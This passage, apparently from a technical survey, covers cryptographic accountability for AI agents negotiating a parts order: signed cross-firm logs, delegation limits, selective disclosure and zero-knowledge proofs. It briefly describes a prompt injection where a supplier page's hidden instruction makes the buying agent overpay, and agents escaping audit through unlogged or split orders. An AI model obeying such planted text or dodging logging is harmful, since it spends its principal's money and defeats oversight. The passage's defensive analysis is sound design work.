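sender        A's buying agent, and the hash of its certificate
receiver      B's selling agent, and the hash of its certificate
input         H(offer at 12 euros)
output        H(acceptance)
grant         H(the manager's grant)
own parent    hash of the previous entry in A's log
other parent  hash of the offer's entry in B's log
signatures    A's buying agent and B's selling agent
```

The sender and receiver fields identify the two agents and the certificates they were using at the time. Without the receiver's name, another supplier that got hold of the acceptance could present it as an order for its own parts.

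The input is what the buying agent read, and the output is what it sent back. As in the Flight Recorder, hashes keep the text private until a dispute. Zhou points out that the input field also prevents A from later inventing a different offer to excuse what its agent did, because B signed the hash of the offer it sent.

The grant field shows which permission the agent relied on. Racioppi's log refers to the exact version of that permission, which matters when a manager cuts a spending limit halfway through a negotiation, as in the procurement case that Reid and colleagues describe. A hash of the grant also hides the 6,500-euro limit from B, which could otherwise raise its price to match. The grant must include a random number, as a commitment does, so that B can't find the limit by guessing.

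The two parent fields connect the logs. The own parent keeps A's entries in order, as in any hash chain. The other parent ties the acceptance to a particular entry that B wrote. If B does the same, the four messages form a single thread across two logs:

```
A's log   a1: request              a2: acceptance, cites b1
B's log   b1: offer, cites a1      b2: delivery notice, cites a2
```

Because B signed b2, which contains the hash of a2, B can no longer claim that the acceptance never arrived. The links still can't order messages that cross. If a revised offer at 14 euros doesn't cite a2, and the acceptance cites only the first offer, whether the revision came in time depends on the firms' contract. The links would look the same if B had read the acceptance and deliberately left out the citation.

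Like an anchored root, a citation doesn't contain the entry itself, so A still needs its own signed copy of the offer in case B refuses to produce b1.

### PeerReview

Computer scientists worked on this problem for ordinary networks long before AI agents. In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, a paper on detecting faulty computers, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel wanted a system that could resolve disputes in which two machines accuse each other of failing. They then built a general one in *PeerReview* (2007).

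Each node, or computer in the network, logs the messages it sends and receives in a hash chain. When it sends a message, it includes a signed copy of its latest chain value, which commits it to everything in its log so far. Recipients pass these signed values to the node's witnesses, which are other nodes that audit it. A witness requests the log, checks it against the signed values and then replays it by feeding the recorded inputs to a reference copy of the software and comparing the outputs with those in the log. If B's pricing software should offer 12 euros for 500 parts but the log contains an offer at 14, the witness finds the mismatch and can prove it to anyone.

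PeerReview can also catch faults that no single partner could see. In one example, a server has 10 units of a resource to lend and grants 8 to one client and 5 to another at the same time. Each grant looks valid to the client that receives it, and the fault appears only when someone compares the two messages. A seller that promises the same 500 parts to two buyers would leave the same kind of evidence.

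Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish exposing a node from suspecting it. A node that sends a wrong message leaves proof that exposes it. If a node stays silent, the network may have lost or delayed the message, so the others can only suspect the node and stop dealing with it until it answers. Neither replay nor a signature can catch a false report about the outside world.

A witness is useful only if it doesn't collude with the node it checks. In the conference talk on *PeerReview* (2007), the team explained that they assign witnesses by a fixed calculation, consistent hashing, for the same reason that Haber and Stornetta used a hash to choose theirs. Witnesses must also be willing to do the work. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) aims to provide the same accountability when nodes are selfish.

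PeerReview fits poorly with agents of different firms for two reasons. First, it requires correct nodes to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but an AI model may answer the same request differently each time. Replay suits the fixed software around the model better. Racioppi's permission check, for example, does not use a model, so a witness could repeat it exactly. The second reason is confidentiality, since a witness has to read a log to replay it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel acknowledge in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that the owners of separate systems may be competitors who are reluctant to share information.

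### The problem of who signs last

Two-sided signing has a weakness at its final step. Suppose A signs the acceptance and sends it to B to countersign. B then has both signatures within its control, and A doesn't. If the market price rises to 15 euros, B can claim that the acceptance never arrived and sell the parts to someone else. If the price falls to 10, B can countersign and hold A to 12. If B signs first, A gets the same choice. In the hotel bookings that Eberhardt and Habiba study, even an honest delay in confirming can leave the airline unsure whether it is already committed.

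Cryptographers call this the fair-exchange problem, and a classical result shows that two parties can't fully solve it on their own. At the start, neither firm can produce a contract with both signatures, and at the end both can. Since messages arrive one at a time, one message must let its recipient produce the contract before the sender can. The recipient can then stop and leave the sender without a contract signed by both. Releasing the signatures in many small pieces shrinks this advantage but doesn't remove it, because one firm still receives its last piece first.

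A third party can close the gap. An escrow service could hold both signatures and release them together, although it would have to handle every deal. The firms could instead agree beforehand that an acceptance binds both sides as soon as A records it in a named transparency log, provided the offer hasn't expired. B could then no longer escape the deal by refusing to countersign. A could still wait until the deadline to decide, but B accepts that whenever it leaves an offer open. The log's operator is the third party in this arrangement, and both firms depend on it to admit A's entry and date it honestly.

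### Chains of grants

All these signatures show which agents made the deal. Firm B also wants to know that firm A will stand behind it. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) describes earlier research on authenticated delegation, which adds tokens to existing login standards. These tokens link an agent to a human principal and set the scope and duration of the agent's authority. The paper's own framework puts the grant of authority in a signed document, separate from the credential that identifies the agent.

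Agents may pass authority on to other agents. Suppose the manager permits the buying agent to spend up to 6,500 euros on parts until Friday. The buying agent then permits a negotiating agent to spend up to 6,200 euros until Wednesday. Before accepting an order from the negotiating agent, a checker verifies the manager's signature on the first grant and the buying agent's signature on the second, and confirms that the second grant stays within the limits of the first. A second grant that ran until Saturday would fail this check because the first ends on Friday.

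Racioppi applies this narrowing rule to every part of a grant. A grant further down the chain may cover fewer tools, add conditions or expire sooner, but it can't cover more tools, drop conditions or expire later. If the manager requires a person to confirm each purchase, the buying agent can't waive that for its helper. The gateway also refuses to act if its list of revoked grants is too old. If the gateway blocks a purchase that the manager would have wanted, the manager can approve it afterwards with a new signed entry, and the refusal stays in the log.

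Narrowing each grant separately doesn't control the total. The buying agent could permit two helpers to spend 6,000 euros each, and both grants would be narrower than the manager's, but together they would allow 12,000. To prevent this, the helpers would have to draw on one shared running total. Racioppi lists how spending quotas interact with delegation as an unresolved design question. His model also handles only a single authority, so passing a revocation from one firm to another remains unsolved.

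When a chain is long, the recipient of an ordinary token may have to trust the last issuer's account of all the earlier steps. In *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, the issuer at each step signs a receipt for the party it added, so the recipient can check the earlier steps separately.

### Certificates bound to a tool list

An agent can change a great deal while its key and certificate stay the same. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to write and test code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. With ordinary certificates, its credentials remain valid even though it can now do things that nobody approved.

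Zhou's remedy is to put a hash of the agent's tools in the certificate. The issuer lists each tool with its version, a hash of its code and its permissions, puts the list in a standard form and hashes it. When the agent asks for access, the checker hashes the current list and compares the two values. If they differ, even because of a routine update to one tool, the check fails until a person or organisation approves a new certificate. Changes to the agent's memory or instructions don't affect the hash.

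That strictness is useful for firm B, which can refuse an order from a buying agent that has gained an unapproved tool, but it could be a nuisance for firm A if its tools change every week. The check can also miss changes. For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only the public description, so a supplier could change the code and keep the description without affecting the certificate. If the agent itself supplies the current list of tools, a compromised agent could present the approved list and use others. A gateway that sees which tools the agent calls is a better source. B also has to see the whole list to repeat the hash, unless the firms use a signature scheme that lets A hide parts of it.

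*InterSAGE* gives each agent an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. An attacker who takes over the operator's servers therefore can't pass off a different code package as the original.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose a thief copies firm B's signing key on Monday and B revokes it on Thursday. Farley treats every receipt under a compromised key as suspect, which would cast doubt on years of honest deals. Figuera accepts more of the receipts by using the transparency log's date as the outside timestamp. Those that entered the log before Thursday stay valid, and later ones fail. But forged receipts from Tuesday and Wednesday still pass, because B had not yet revoked the key.

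An agent can also sign a bad deal with its own key. Suppose the buying agent reads a supplier's web page with a hidden instruction to accept any price, and it accepts 14 euros. The signature is valid, the certificate matches and the acceptance cites the right offer. Zhou notes that signature and certificate checks also succeed when an agent secretly runs a different model. The hashes of the agent's inputs may help an investigator find the page with the hidden instruction, if the log covers that page and someone kept its text.

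The grant's spending limit is the remaining protection. At 14 euros a unit, the order comes to 7,000 euros, so a gateway that enforces the 6,500-euro limit would block it. If the hidden instruction had asked for 12.90 euros, the total would have been 6,450 euros and the order would have gone through. Racioppi accepts this limitation of his design, in which a misled agent can still do anything its grant allows.

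## Showing part of a record: selective disclosure and what it still leaks

Suppose an outside auditor asks firm A what it paid for the 500 parts. A is willing to show the agreed price, but the purchase record also lists A's approved suppliers and the spending limit of its buying agent. An ordinary signature covers the whole record, so if A blacks out those two fields, the signature no longer verifies. Selective disclosure lets A reveal chosen parts of a signed record while the signature still verifies.

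A's gateway signed the record when the deal closed. It has four fields:

```
price per part        12 euros
quantity              500
approved suppliers    eight firms
spending limit        6,500 euros
```

A can keep the last two private with salted hashes, with a signature scheme called BBS, or by encrypting its log entries under separate keys. Each method leaks some information, especially if people who saw different parts of the record combine what they saw.

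### Salted hashes

A JSON Web Token is a signed set of named values that many websites use for logins. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, define a version called SD-JWT whose fields the owner can reveal separately. The IETF published it as a proposed standard. For A's record it works like this:

1. For each field, the gateway picks a random value, the salt, and joins the salt, the field's name and its contents into a piece of text called a disclosure.
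2. The gateway hashes each disclosure, shuffles the hashes so that their order reveals nothing, and signs the list.
3. A's finance department receives the signed list and all four disclosures.
4. The finance department sends the auditor the signed list and the price disclosure.
5. The auditor checks the gateway's signature, hashes the disclosure and looks for the result in the list.

Before shuffling, the list contains these four hashes:

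```
H(salt1, "price per part", 12)
H(salt2, "quantity", 500)
H(salt3, "approved suppliers", the eight names)
H(salt4, "spending limit", 6500)
```

If the finance department changes 12 to 11 before sending the disclosure, the disclosure's hash won't be in the list. The format also avoids mismatches between "12" and "12.00", because the auditor hashes the exact text that the gateway wrote.

The salt stops the auditor from guessing the hidden fields, as the random number does in a commitment. Without it, even the supplier list would be easy to guess. If the industry has 20 plausible suppliers and A lists them alphabetically, there are only 2²⁰ possible lists (about a million), and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second. With a 128-bit salt, the minimum that Fett and colleagues recommend, the auditor would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for each guess. Each field needs its own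 salt. If the gateway used one salt for the whole record, disclosing the price would reveal it, and the auditor could then guess the limit.

The signature shows only that A's gateway committed to a price of 12 euros. Firm B could confirm the price without learning A's limit. The gateway would send B's agent the signed list with the price and quantity disclosures, and B's agent would check them and sign the list too. B's signature would also cover the hashes of A's supplier list and limit, even though B wouldn't know those values, so it should specify which fields B's agent checked.

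Even with good salts, the auditor can see that the record has four fields. If the gateway leaves the supplier field visible and hides only the names inside it, the auditor can also count the suppliers. The gateway can prevent this by hashing each name separately and then hiding the whole field under another hash. But Fett and colleagues forbid issuers from hiding anything a checker needs to judge whether the record is valid, such as its expiry date.

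The auditor can also draw inferences from the fields A reveals. If the auditor knows the quantity from a delivery note, it can work out that the order came to 6,000 euros. If A's gateway blocks orders above the limit, the auditor can also infer that the limit was at least 6,000 euros.

Once the auditor has the signed list and the price disclosure, it can pass them to a competitor, who can verify the price too. SD-JWT's optional key binding limits what others can do with a copy. The signed list contains A's public key, and at each showing A signs the chosen disclosures together with the auditor's name and a fresh value. Nobody else can then present the record as its owner, and nobody between A and the auditor can drop a disclosure unnoticed. But key binding doesn't keep the price confidential, because the competitor can ignore the missing signature from A.

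### Hiding the number of fields

The number of hidden fields can reveal information. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (Buldini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose health credential has 20 fields. To get a discount at a fitness centre, the patient reveals only the health centre and the last check-up. The fitness centre sees that many fields are hidden and may speculate about an illness.

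SD-JWT can hide the number of fields with decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that match no field. If A's gateway pads every record to 20 hashes, the auditor can't tell how many are real, though the padding makes the record larger.

Buldini and colleagues propose a different format, CSD-JWT, which replaces the list of hashes with a cryptographic accumulator, a single fixed-length value that commits to all the fields. The issuer, here A's gateway, uses a secret key to compute the accumulator and a witness for each field, a short value that proves the field is in the accumulator. To show the price, A sends the accumulator, the price and its witness, and the auditor checks them with the gateway's public key. Buldini and colleagues argue, without a formal proof, that this reveals nothing about the other fields or how many there are. The finance department can't make new witnesses because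 it would need the gateway's secret key, and anyone with that key could add false fields.

Hiding the number of fields protects the patient, but it can also keep an auditor from noticing that a field is undisclosed. Suppose the purchase record had a fifth field in which B promised to refund one euro per part, making the true price 11 euros. With SD-JWT and no decoys, the auditor would see five hashes where A's purchase records normally have four, and could ask about the extra one. With CSD-JWT, the auditor would not have that clue. An auditor can avoid this problem by requiring a fixed set of fields with visible names and hidden contents, which SD-JWT allows.

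### BBS signatures

SD-JWT and CSD-JWT show every checker the same list or accumulator, so two checkers can tell that they saw the same record. BBS (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham) signatures avoid this. In IETF's *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2024), the issuer signs many messages with one constant-size signature. For each showing, the owner makes a fresh zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature on the messages it reveals, without showing the signature itself.

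In the parts order, the gateway signs the four fields as four messages and gives the signature to A's finance department. To show the price, the department's software combines the signature with new random numbers to produce values that look unrelated to it. The software then proves that it has the random numbers and the three hidden fields that connect these values to a valid signature. The auditor checks the proof with the gateway's public key and learns that the gateway signed a record with 12 euros in the price field. The proof contains one number for each hidden field, so the auditor can still count the fields. According to the IETF draft's abstract, the proof reveals nothing about the contents of the hidden fields or about the signature itself.

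If A shows the price to the auditor on Monday and to its bank on Tuesday, the two proofs share no value that would link them. But if the auditor asks for the price on Monday and the quantity on Wednesday, A could take them from different orders, and the auditor couldn't tell from the proofs. The auditor should therefore ask for both fields in a single proof, or have A reveal the order number each time.

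Zhou applies a variant, BBS+, to the certificates that list an agent's tools. Zhou points out that showing firm B the full certificate would reveal which proprietary tools firm A's agent uses, its model version and its rate limits. With BBS+, the agent could prove that its certificate is valid and that it meets B's conditions without showing the rest.

BBS is less settled than SD-JWT. The IETF text is still a draft, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)'s *Data Integrity BBS Cryptosuites v1.0* is a candidate recommendation draft, a stage before a finished web standard. In a design review of the W3C proposal, Thomson (2024) objected that nobody had independently analysed its claims of unlinkability. The software rearranges a credential and transforms its identifiers before signing it with BBS, and a mistake in those steps could leak information that BBS would hide. A firm that wants unlinkable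 showings therefore needs a review of the whole format as well as the signature scheme.

### Proving that the limit covered the order

The auditor might also ask whether the agent's limit covered the 6,000-euro order. BBS by itself can reveal the limit or hide it, but it can't prove that a hidden limit was at least 6,000 euros. That requires an additional proof about the hidden number, and some guarantee that it is the number the gateway signed.

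Bormann (2026), in *JWP-BBS*, a draft credential format, provides a place for such additions. The main BBS proof includes a fresh commitment to the hidden field, and the added proof refers to the same commitment. Bormann uses Pedersen commitments, which allow arithmetic on hidden numbers. If G and K are two fixed points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number, the commitment to A's limit is

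```
C = limit × G + r × K
```

Anyone can subtract 6,000 × G from C without knowing the limit, which gives a commitment to the limit minus 6,000, here 500. A has to prove that this hidden number isn't negative. A common method is to write it in binary, commit to each digit, and prove that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the hidden number. With 20 digits, the proof works for any difference from 0 to 1,048,575. If the limit had been 5,900 euros, the difference would be −100. In the arithmetic of these curves, −100 wraps round to a number about 77 digits long, which can't fit into 20 binary digits, so A couldn't complete the proof.

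The auditor learns only that the limit was at least 6,000 euros and within the range covered by the proof. Several such proofs can reveal more. If A also proves that the limit was at least 6,250, then at least 6,400, but refuses at 6,600, the auditor can infer that it was probably between 6,400 and 6,600, so A should prove only the statement the audit needs.

Salted hashes can handle the same request if the firms know in advance what an auditor will ask. The gateway could add a field called "limit covered the order", set to "yes", and A could reveal that field alone. The auditor would then depend on the gateway to have compared them correctly, whereas the range proof checks the comparison against the signed limit. For unforeseen questions, A needs a range proof or a general proof system. In workshop slides, Tessaro contrasts schemes such as BBS, which are light but less flexible, with general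 zero-knowledge proofs, which can work with any credential format but are slow and complex.

### Encrypted log entries

Selective disclosure may require opening a few entries in a long log instead of a few fields in one record. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event's payload and stores it separately from the event record, which holds the payload's hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues wanted an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand to receive the keys to only those three.

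Their recorder derives every key from one master secret. It uses a key derivation function, KDF below, that turns a secret and a label into a new key and that nobody can feasibly reverse:

```
K_t     = KDF(master secret, label of epoch t)
k_{t,i} = KDF(K_t, label of event i)
```

Suppose A's acceptance at 12 euros is event 31 of epoch 7. A gives the auditor the encrypted payload, the key k_{7,31}, the event record and its Merkle proof. The auditor decrypts the payload and checks it against the event record and the blockchain as before. The key doesn't help the auditor open event 32, because the auditor can't derive K_7 from k_{7,31}. Anyone who has K_7 can derive the key to every event in epoch 7, and anyone who has the master secret can open the whole log.

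Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this protects A only in a cooperative audit. If a court orders A to hand over K_7, all 100 events in that epoch become readable. Shorter epochs would expose fewer events per key. Independent random keys for each event would remove the epoch key, but A would have to store them all, and a court could still demand every one. The master secret also needs protection from intruders, since anyone who copies it can read old payloads as well as new ones.

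The method reveals a whole payload at a time, which may disclose too much in the parts order. A payload can include the agent's proposed action, the policy check, any human approval with the prompt that the approver saw, and the result. If the prompt read "Approve 6,000 euros? Limit: 6,500 euros", an auditor given the key to read the price could also read the limit. To reveal only the price, A would have to record them in separate events or use salted hashes inside the payload.

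The event record always gives the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity in plain text. A tool called "order_from_firm_B" would reveal a supplier, and a run of calls every few seconds would reveal how long the agents negotiated. The event record also contains the hash of the unencrypted payload. If a payload has a predictable format and no random value in it, someone with the event record can guess the payload and check each guess, as with an unsalted hash.

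The public blockchain reveals less detail to many more people. Each posting shows which account made it and when. If every epoch has 100 events, an observer can estimate how busy A's agents are from the time between postings. Closing epochs at fixed times would hide this, but the epochs would then vary in size.

### What two checkers can put together

Two disclosures are linkable if someone can tell that they come from the same agent or principal. Suppose A uses SD-JWT to show the auditor the price, 12 euros per part, and a freight company the quantity, 500 parts. Both receive the same signed list of hashes. If they compare copies, they can tell that the price and quantity belong to one order and work out that A spent 6,000 euros, although A told neither of them the total.

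| Method | What repeats at every showing | How A could avoid the repetition |
|---|---|---|
| SD-JWT | The signature, the hashes and any holder key | Use a new copy of the record each time |
| CSD-JWT | The accumulator and the holder's identifier | Use separate credentials with separate identifiers |
| BBS | Nothing in the proof itself | No extra step |
| Encrypted log entries | The recorder's identity | Run separate recorders |

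Fett and colleagues suggest that an SD-JWT issuer sign a batch of copies, so that the holder can show a different one to each checker. Every copy needs new salts and a new holder key. The issuer also has to make the timestamps less precise, for example by rounding them down to the start of the day, because two copies signed in the same second would be easy to match.

Batches don't help if the issuer and a checker work together, because the issuer knows which copies it gave to whom and the checker can send back the one it received. Fett and colleagues say that no method based on salted hashes can prevent this. They warn that a government that issues credentials could order checkers to report them, and that a large company could pressure checkers to do the same. This hardly matters for A's purchase record, because the issuer is A's own gateway, but it matters much more if an outside body, such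 as a bank, certifies what A's agent may spend.

However, a record signed by A's own gateway shows that it came from A, so an unlinkable proof would hide which of A's agents made the purchase but not that the agent works for A. To hide the firm, A would need an issuer that serves many firms.

Revocation checks can undo some of this privacy. If B asks the bank whether the agent's authority is still valid, the bank learns that its customer is dealing with B, and when. If the bank instead publishes a list covering many credentials, B can download the whole list without naming the one it wants, though the time of the download can still reveal something. And if A's agent must reveal a serial number for B to look up, that number links every showing of the credential, even with BBS.

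Anchored logs create a similar problem because an inclusion proof for A's purchase record identifies one entry in one tree. If A sends the same proof to the auditor and the freight company, they can match their copies, and a BBS signature on the record doesn't prevent this. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest future work on zero-knowledge proofs that an event is in the tree and met a policy, without revealing its payload. Such a proof could also hide which entry it refers to.

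Information outside the record, such as a network address, an unusual price or a delivery address, can also link showings. B has to know where to send 500 parts, so A can't stay anonymous to B for long. Unlinkable showings are more useful before a purchase, when A's agent asks ten suppliers for prices and A doesn't want them to compare requests and work out how much A needs.

### When an audit has to name the agent

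Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that liability is perhaps the strongest reason to identify an agent. If an agent exceeds its budget, someone has to find out who was involved and what authority each of them had. But Flanagan worries that the identifiers needed for this will also let services connect a person's activities. An agent's requests can reveal more than web browsing does. A list of airline websites shows that someone is planning a trip. Instructions to an agent might also show that the traveller has a medical condition, has a spending limit and is going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

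Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. That is enough to decide whether to accept one request, but an audit usually has to link several requests. Suppose a bank certifies with a BBS signature that firm A's buying agent may spend 6,500 euros in total. The agent orders parts for 6,000 euros from firm B and proves that its limit covers the order. Then it does the same at firm C. Both proofs are valid, and neither supplier can tell that the agent has spent 12,000 euros.

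One compromise gives the agent a different pseudonym with each supplier. In Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, an IETF draft, the agent has a secret number that the issuer has signed without seeing it. The agent combines this secret with a context, such as the supplier's name. In simplified form:

```
point     = the context, hashed to a point on an elliptic curve
pseudonym = secret × point
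```

The agent sends B the pseudonym with a proof that it computed the pseudonym from the signed secret. The pseudonym for the context "firm B" is the same each time, so B can recognise a returning customer and add up its orders. C sees a different pseudonym and can't feasibly connect it to the one B has. The issuer can't recognise the pseudonyms either. The issuer adds a random number of its own to the secret while signing it, so that an agent can't choose another agent's secret.

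This protection fails if B and C both ask for the context "parts suppliers", because they will see the same pseudonym. A's software should therefore refuse any context that isn't specific to one supplier. When the contexts are separate, B and C still can't detect that the agent has spent its limit twice.

Kalos and Bernstein describe a monitor that can link purchases made under different pseudonyms. In their invented example, a company licensed to buy hazardous chemicals uses a different pseudonym with each vendor, so the vendors can't fix prices together or work out its secret formulas. The vendors must report every purchase to the monitor, along with the pseudonym and context. The company gives its secret only to the monitor, which can then recompute the pseudonyms and add up the purchases. In the parts order, the monitor would find two orders of 6,000 euros against a limit of 6,500. It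 couldn't place orders in the agent's name, because that would also require the issuer's signature on the secret. However, the total will be wrong if C fails to report its sale.

The secret links every purchase made under that credential, including undisputed ones. If A keeps the secret until there is a dispute, A may refuse to hand it over or claim to have lost it. If A deposits it in advance, the monitor can look at A's purchases at any time. A contract can restrict this access to cases with a court order or a formal complaint, but the cryptography doesn't enforce that restriction.

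A could make misuse harder by splitting the secret into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. The bank would hold one and an arbitrator the other, so neither could recompute a pseudonym alone. For a dispute with B, each would multiply its number by the point for "firm B", and the two results would add up to A's pseudonym with B. They could then confirm that A's agent placed the order without revealing the secret or A's pseudonyms with other suppliers. The bank and the arbitrator could still misuse the secret if they colluded.

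Pseudonyms also protect privacy for less time than BBS proofs do. According to W3C's *Data Integrity meeting summary for 2025-03-14* (2025), BBS proofs have everlasting unlinkability, while pseudonyms stay unlinkable only as long as a certain calculation is too hard. A powerful quantum computer could make that calculation feasible, and an auditor's archive might still exist by then. W3C's *Data Integrity 2025-04-25* minutes (2025) record Greg Bernstein's proposal to give each holder several secrets, which would keep a fixed number of pseudonyms unlinkable even then. An agent with more suppliers than that number would lose the guarantee.

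Fett and colleagues advise checkers to delete an SD-JWT after verifying it and to keep it out of log files, because a thief who steals signed data can prove to others that it is genuine. An auditor who follows this advice can keep a note that the price was 12 euros but can't prove it later. The standard allows exceptions for legal audit requirements if the storage is secure and someone has assessed the effect on privacy. Zhou's ledger records the agents' identifiers in every entry, which helps attribute deals to agents but also lets anyone who can read the ledger follow an agent from deal to deal, even if the agent used BBS+ to hide its tools.

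Linkable records may be acceptable to two firms that trade parts. They know each other's names from the invoice, and they mostly want to hide prices, limits and suppliers, which salted hashes can hide. People who send agents to look for housing, medical care or a new job have more to lose from linkable records. In the EU they may have little choice of format. Fujie and Suzuki (2026) report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* that the EU's digital identity wallets must support two credential formats, one based on SD-JWT and one called mdoc. Both use salted hashes, so an issuer and a service that share their data can recognise the credential however little of it the agent reveals.

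## Proving a computation without showing it: zero-knowledge proofs and replay

A BBS proof covers a few fields of one signed record. An auditor may have a broader question, such as whether any of firm A's agents placed an order above 10,000 euros last year. Firm A could answer by handing over every purchase record. It could also prove the answer without showing the records, or let the auditor rerun the same software and compare the results.

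### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system involves a prover, here firm A, and a verifier, here the auditor. Cryptographers define three properties:

- completeness: if the statement is true and A follows the procedure, the auditor accepts the proof;
- soundness: if the statement is false, A has only a negligible chance of getting the auditor to accept it, however A cheats;
- zero knowledge: the auditor learns that the statement is true and nothing else.

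Nobody can list everything an auditor might learn from a proof, so the formal definition of zero knowledge requires a simulator, a program that doesn't have A's records but can produce imitation proofs that look like real ones. It can do this because it may choose the auditor's random questions in advance, which A can't do. If the auditor could have produced the same kind of transcript without the records, the real transcript reveals nothing about them.

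A proof system is complete if an honest prover can always use it to prove a true statement. This doesn't guarantee that the log is complete, in the sense of containing everything it should, so an agent could use a complete proof system to prove something about a log with half its entries missing.

### From a statement to a short proof

A's software first turns the statement into a circuit, a fixed list of equations that use only addition and multiplication. For the order of 500 parts at 12 euros, the equations could be:

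```
price × quantity = total            12 × 500 = 6,000
total + slack = 10,000              6,000 + 4,000 = 10,000
slack = b0 + 2·b1 + 4·b2 + ... + 8,192·b13
b × (b − 1) = 0                     for each digit b0 to b13
H(salt ‖ price ‖ quantity) = h      h is the entry in the log
```

The auditor sees only the 10,000 and h. The binary digits keep the slack from being negative, as in the earlier proof about A's spending limit.

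If a programmer forgets an equation, A can cheat. Without the fourth line, A could "prove" that an order of 14,000 euros obeys the rule. The slack would be −4,000, which A could enter as the first digit, with 0 for the rest. Soundness applies only to the equations as written, so the auditor also needs someone to check that those equations express the rule.

The hash needs far more equations than the arithmetic. In *NanoZK*, a proof system for language models, Wang (2026) puts one SHA-256 hash at about 25,000 equations. Many designers use hash functions that need fewer.

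In one common design, the software then compresses the equations into a short proof:

1. A's software encodes the filled-in numbers as polynomials, arranged so that every equation holds only if two combined polynomials are identical.
2. It sends the auditor commitments to the polynomials.
3. The auditor picks a random number, and A reveals the polynomials' values at that number, with evidence that they match the commitments.
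4. The auditor checks that the two combined values are equal.

One random check is enough because two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. With a million equations and a number system of about 10⁷⁶ values, a false statement would pass at roughly one point in 10⁷⁰. A's software also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the values it reveals don't disclose the order.

The auditor doesn't have to take part while A makes the proof. A's software can get the "random" number by hashing the commitments and the statement, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. A can't choose a convenient number because any change to the commitments changes the hash. Anyone, including a judge, can then check the proof later.

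Anything else included in this hash becomes tied to the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) uses this to bind a proof to a particular rule and version, a one-time number, the action it is meant to authorise and both agents' identities. Without this binding, A's agent could take a proof it made for firm B and show it to firm C.

Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone uses secret random numbers to create the keys for making and checking proofs. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so A shouldn't run the setup alone. NanoZK avoids a trusted setup, but Wang notes that a quantum computer could break its security.

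### Proofs about a committed log

The simplest statement about a log is that it contains a certain entry. An ordinary Merkle proof shows this but reveals the entry's position. To hide the position, A can put the Merkle check inside a circuit. If last year's log has 10,000 orders, the circuit needs about 15 hashes, or 375,000 equations at Wang's figure for SHA-256.

The auditor's question about orders above 10,000 euros is harder, because the circuit has to read every entry. It repeats the five-line check for each order and rebuilds the whole tree, which takes about 20,000 hashes and half a billion equations. A can spread out the work by making a proof for each day's orders. The auditor should check that the root in the proof is the one A lodged with an outside party, since A could otherwise prepare a second, cleaner log.

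*AgentProof*, a small proof of concept published on GitHub, checks an agent's action log against a policy. The verifier learns whether the log complied without seeing the log or the policy. According to its documentation, *AgentProof* doesn't prove which model the agent used or what was in the prompt.

A proof that every committed order obeyed the rule doesn't cover orders that A never committed. Suppose the limit is 10,000 euros, and the buying agent places an order for 14,000 euros on a supplier's website that the harness doesn't log. The circuit checks the 10,000 orders in the tree, which are all below the limit, and A gets a valid proof. If A had logged nothing, the statement would still be true, because an empty log contains no order above the limit. Better cryptography can't fix this, because the statement covers only committed orders.

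The agent could also stay within the rule by splitting the purchase into two logged orders of 7,000 euros. A circuit can catch this by adding up each supplier's orders for the day, but only if the auditor thought to ask for that check.

### Proofs that a named model wrote the output

Suppose firm A pays a provider to run a particular model for its buying agent. The provider could save money by running a smaller one instead, and the agent's signatures would still verify. Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into a model's output, and a proof of inference is meant to detect such a substitution.

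The provider publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. With each output, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that output from the given input, without revealing the weights. In Wang's scheme, the verifier compares the commitment with the one announced for the advertised model. Anyone can compute that commitment if the weights are public, but if they are secret, someone has to vouch that they belong to the model the provider named. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) warn in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that such a proof also doesn't show how much computation the provider did.

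Most of a language model's work is multiplication and addition, which suits a circuit. Some steps, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, can't be expressed simply as multiplication and addition. NanoZK replaces each of these steps with a table of 65,536 precomputed values and proves that every result came from the table. The circuit also works with whole numbers, so the software has to round the model's decimals. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible loss of precision among the main difficulties of such proofs. The loss can be small; in Wang's tests, the tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

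A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model picks when two words have nearly equal scores. The provider therefore has to serve the same rounded version that it proves, or some honestly generated outputs will fail verification. If the model picks words at random, the provider must also fix the random seed in advance.

Researchers have demonstrated these proofs mostly on small models. The usual test case is GPT-2, released in 2019, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier GPT-2 system, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), as a partial implementation for a single token (a word or piece of a word). DeepProve covers all the tokens of an answer, for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. Wang's NanoZK gives each layer of the model its own proof and links the proofs with a hash chain. Wang measured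 complete layers only up to a width of 128 (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). The figures for GPT-2, which has a width of 768, are projections.

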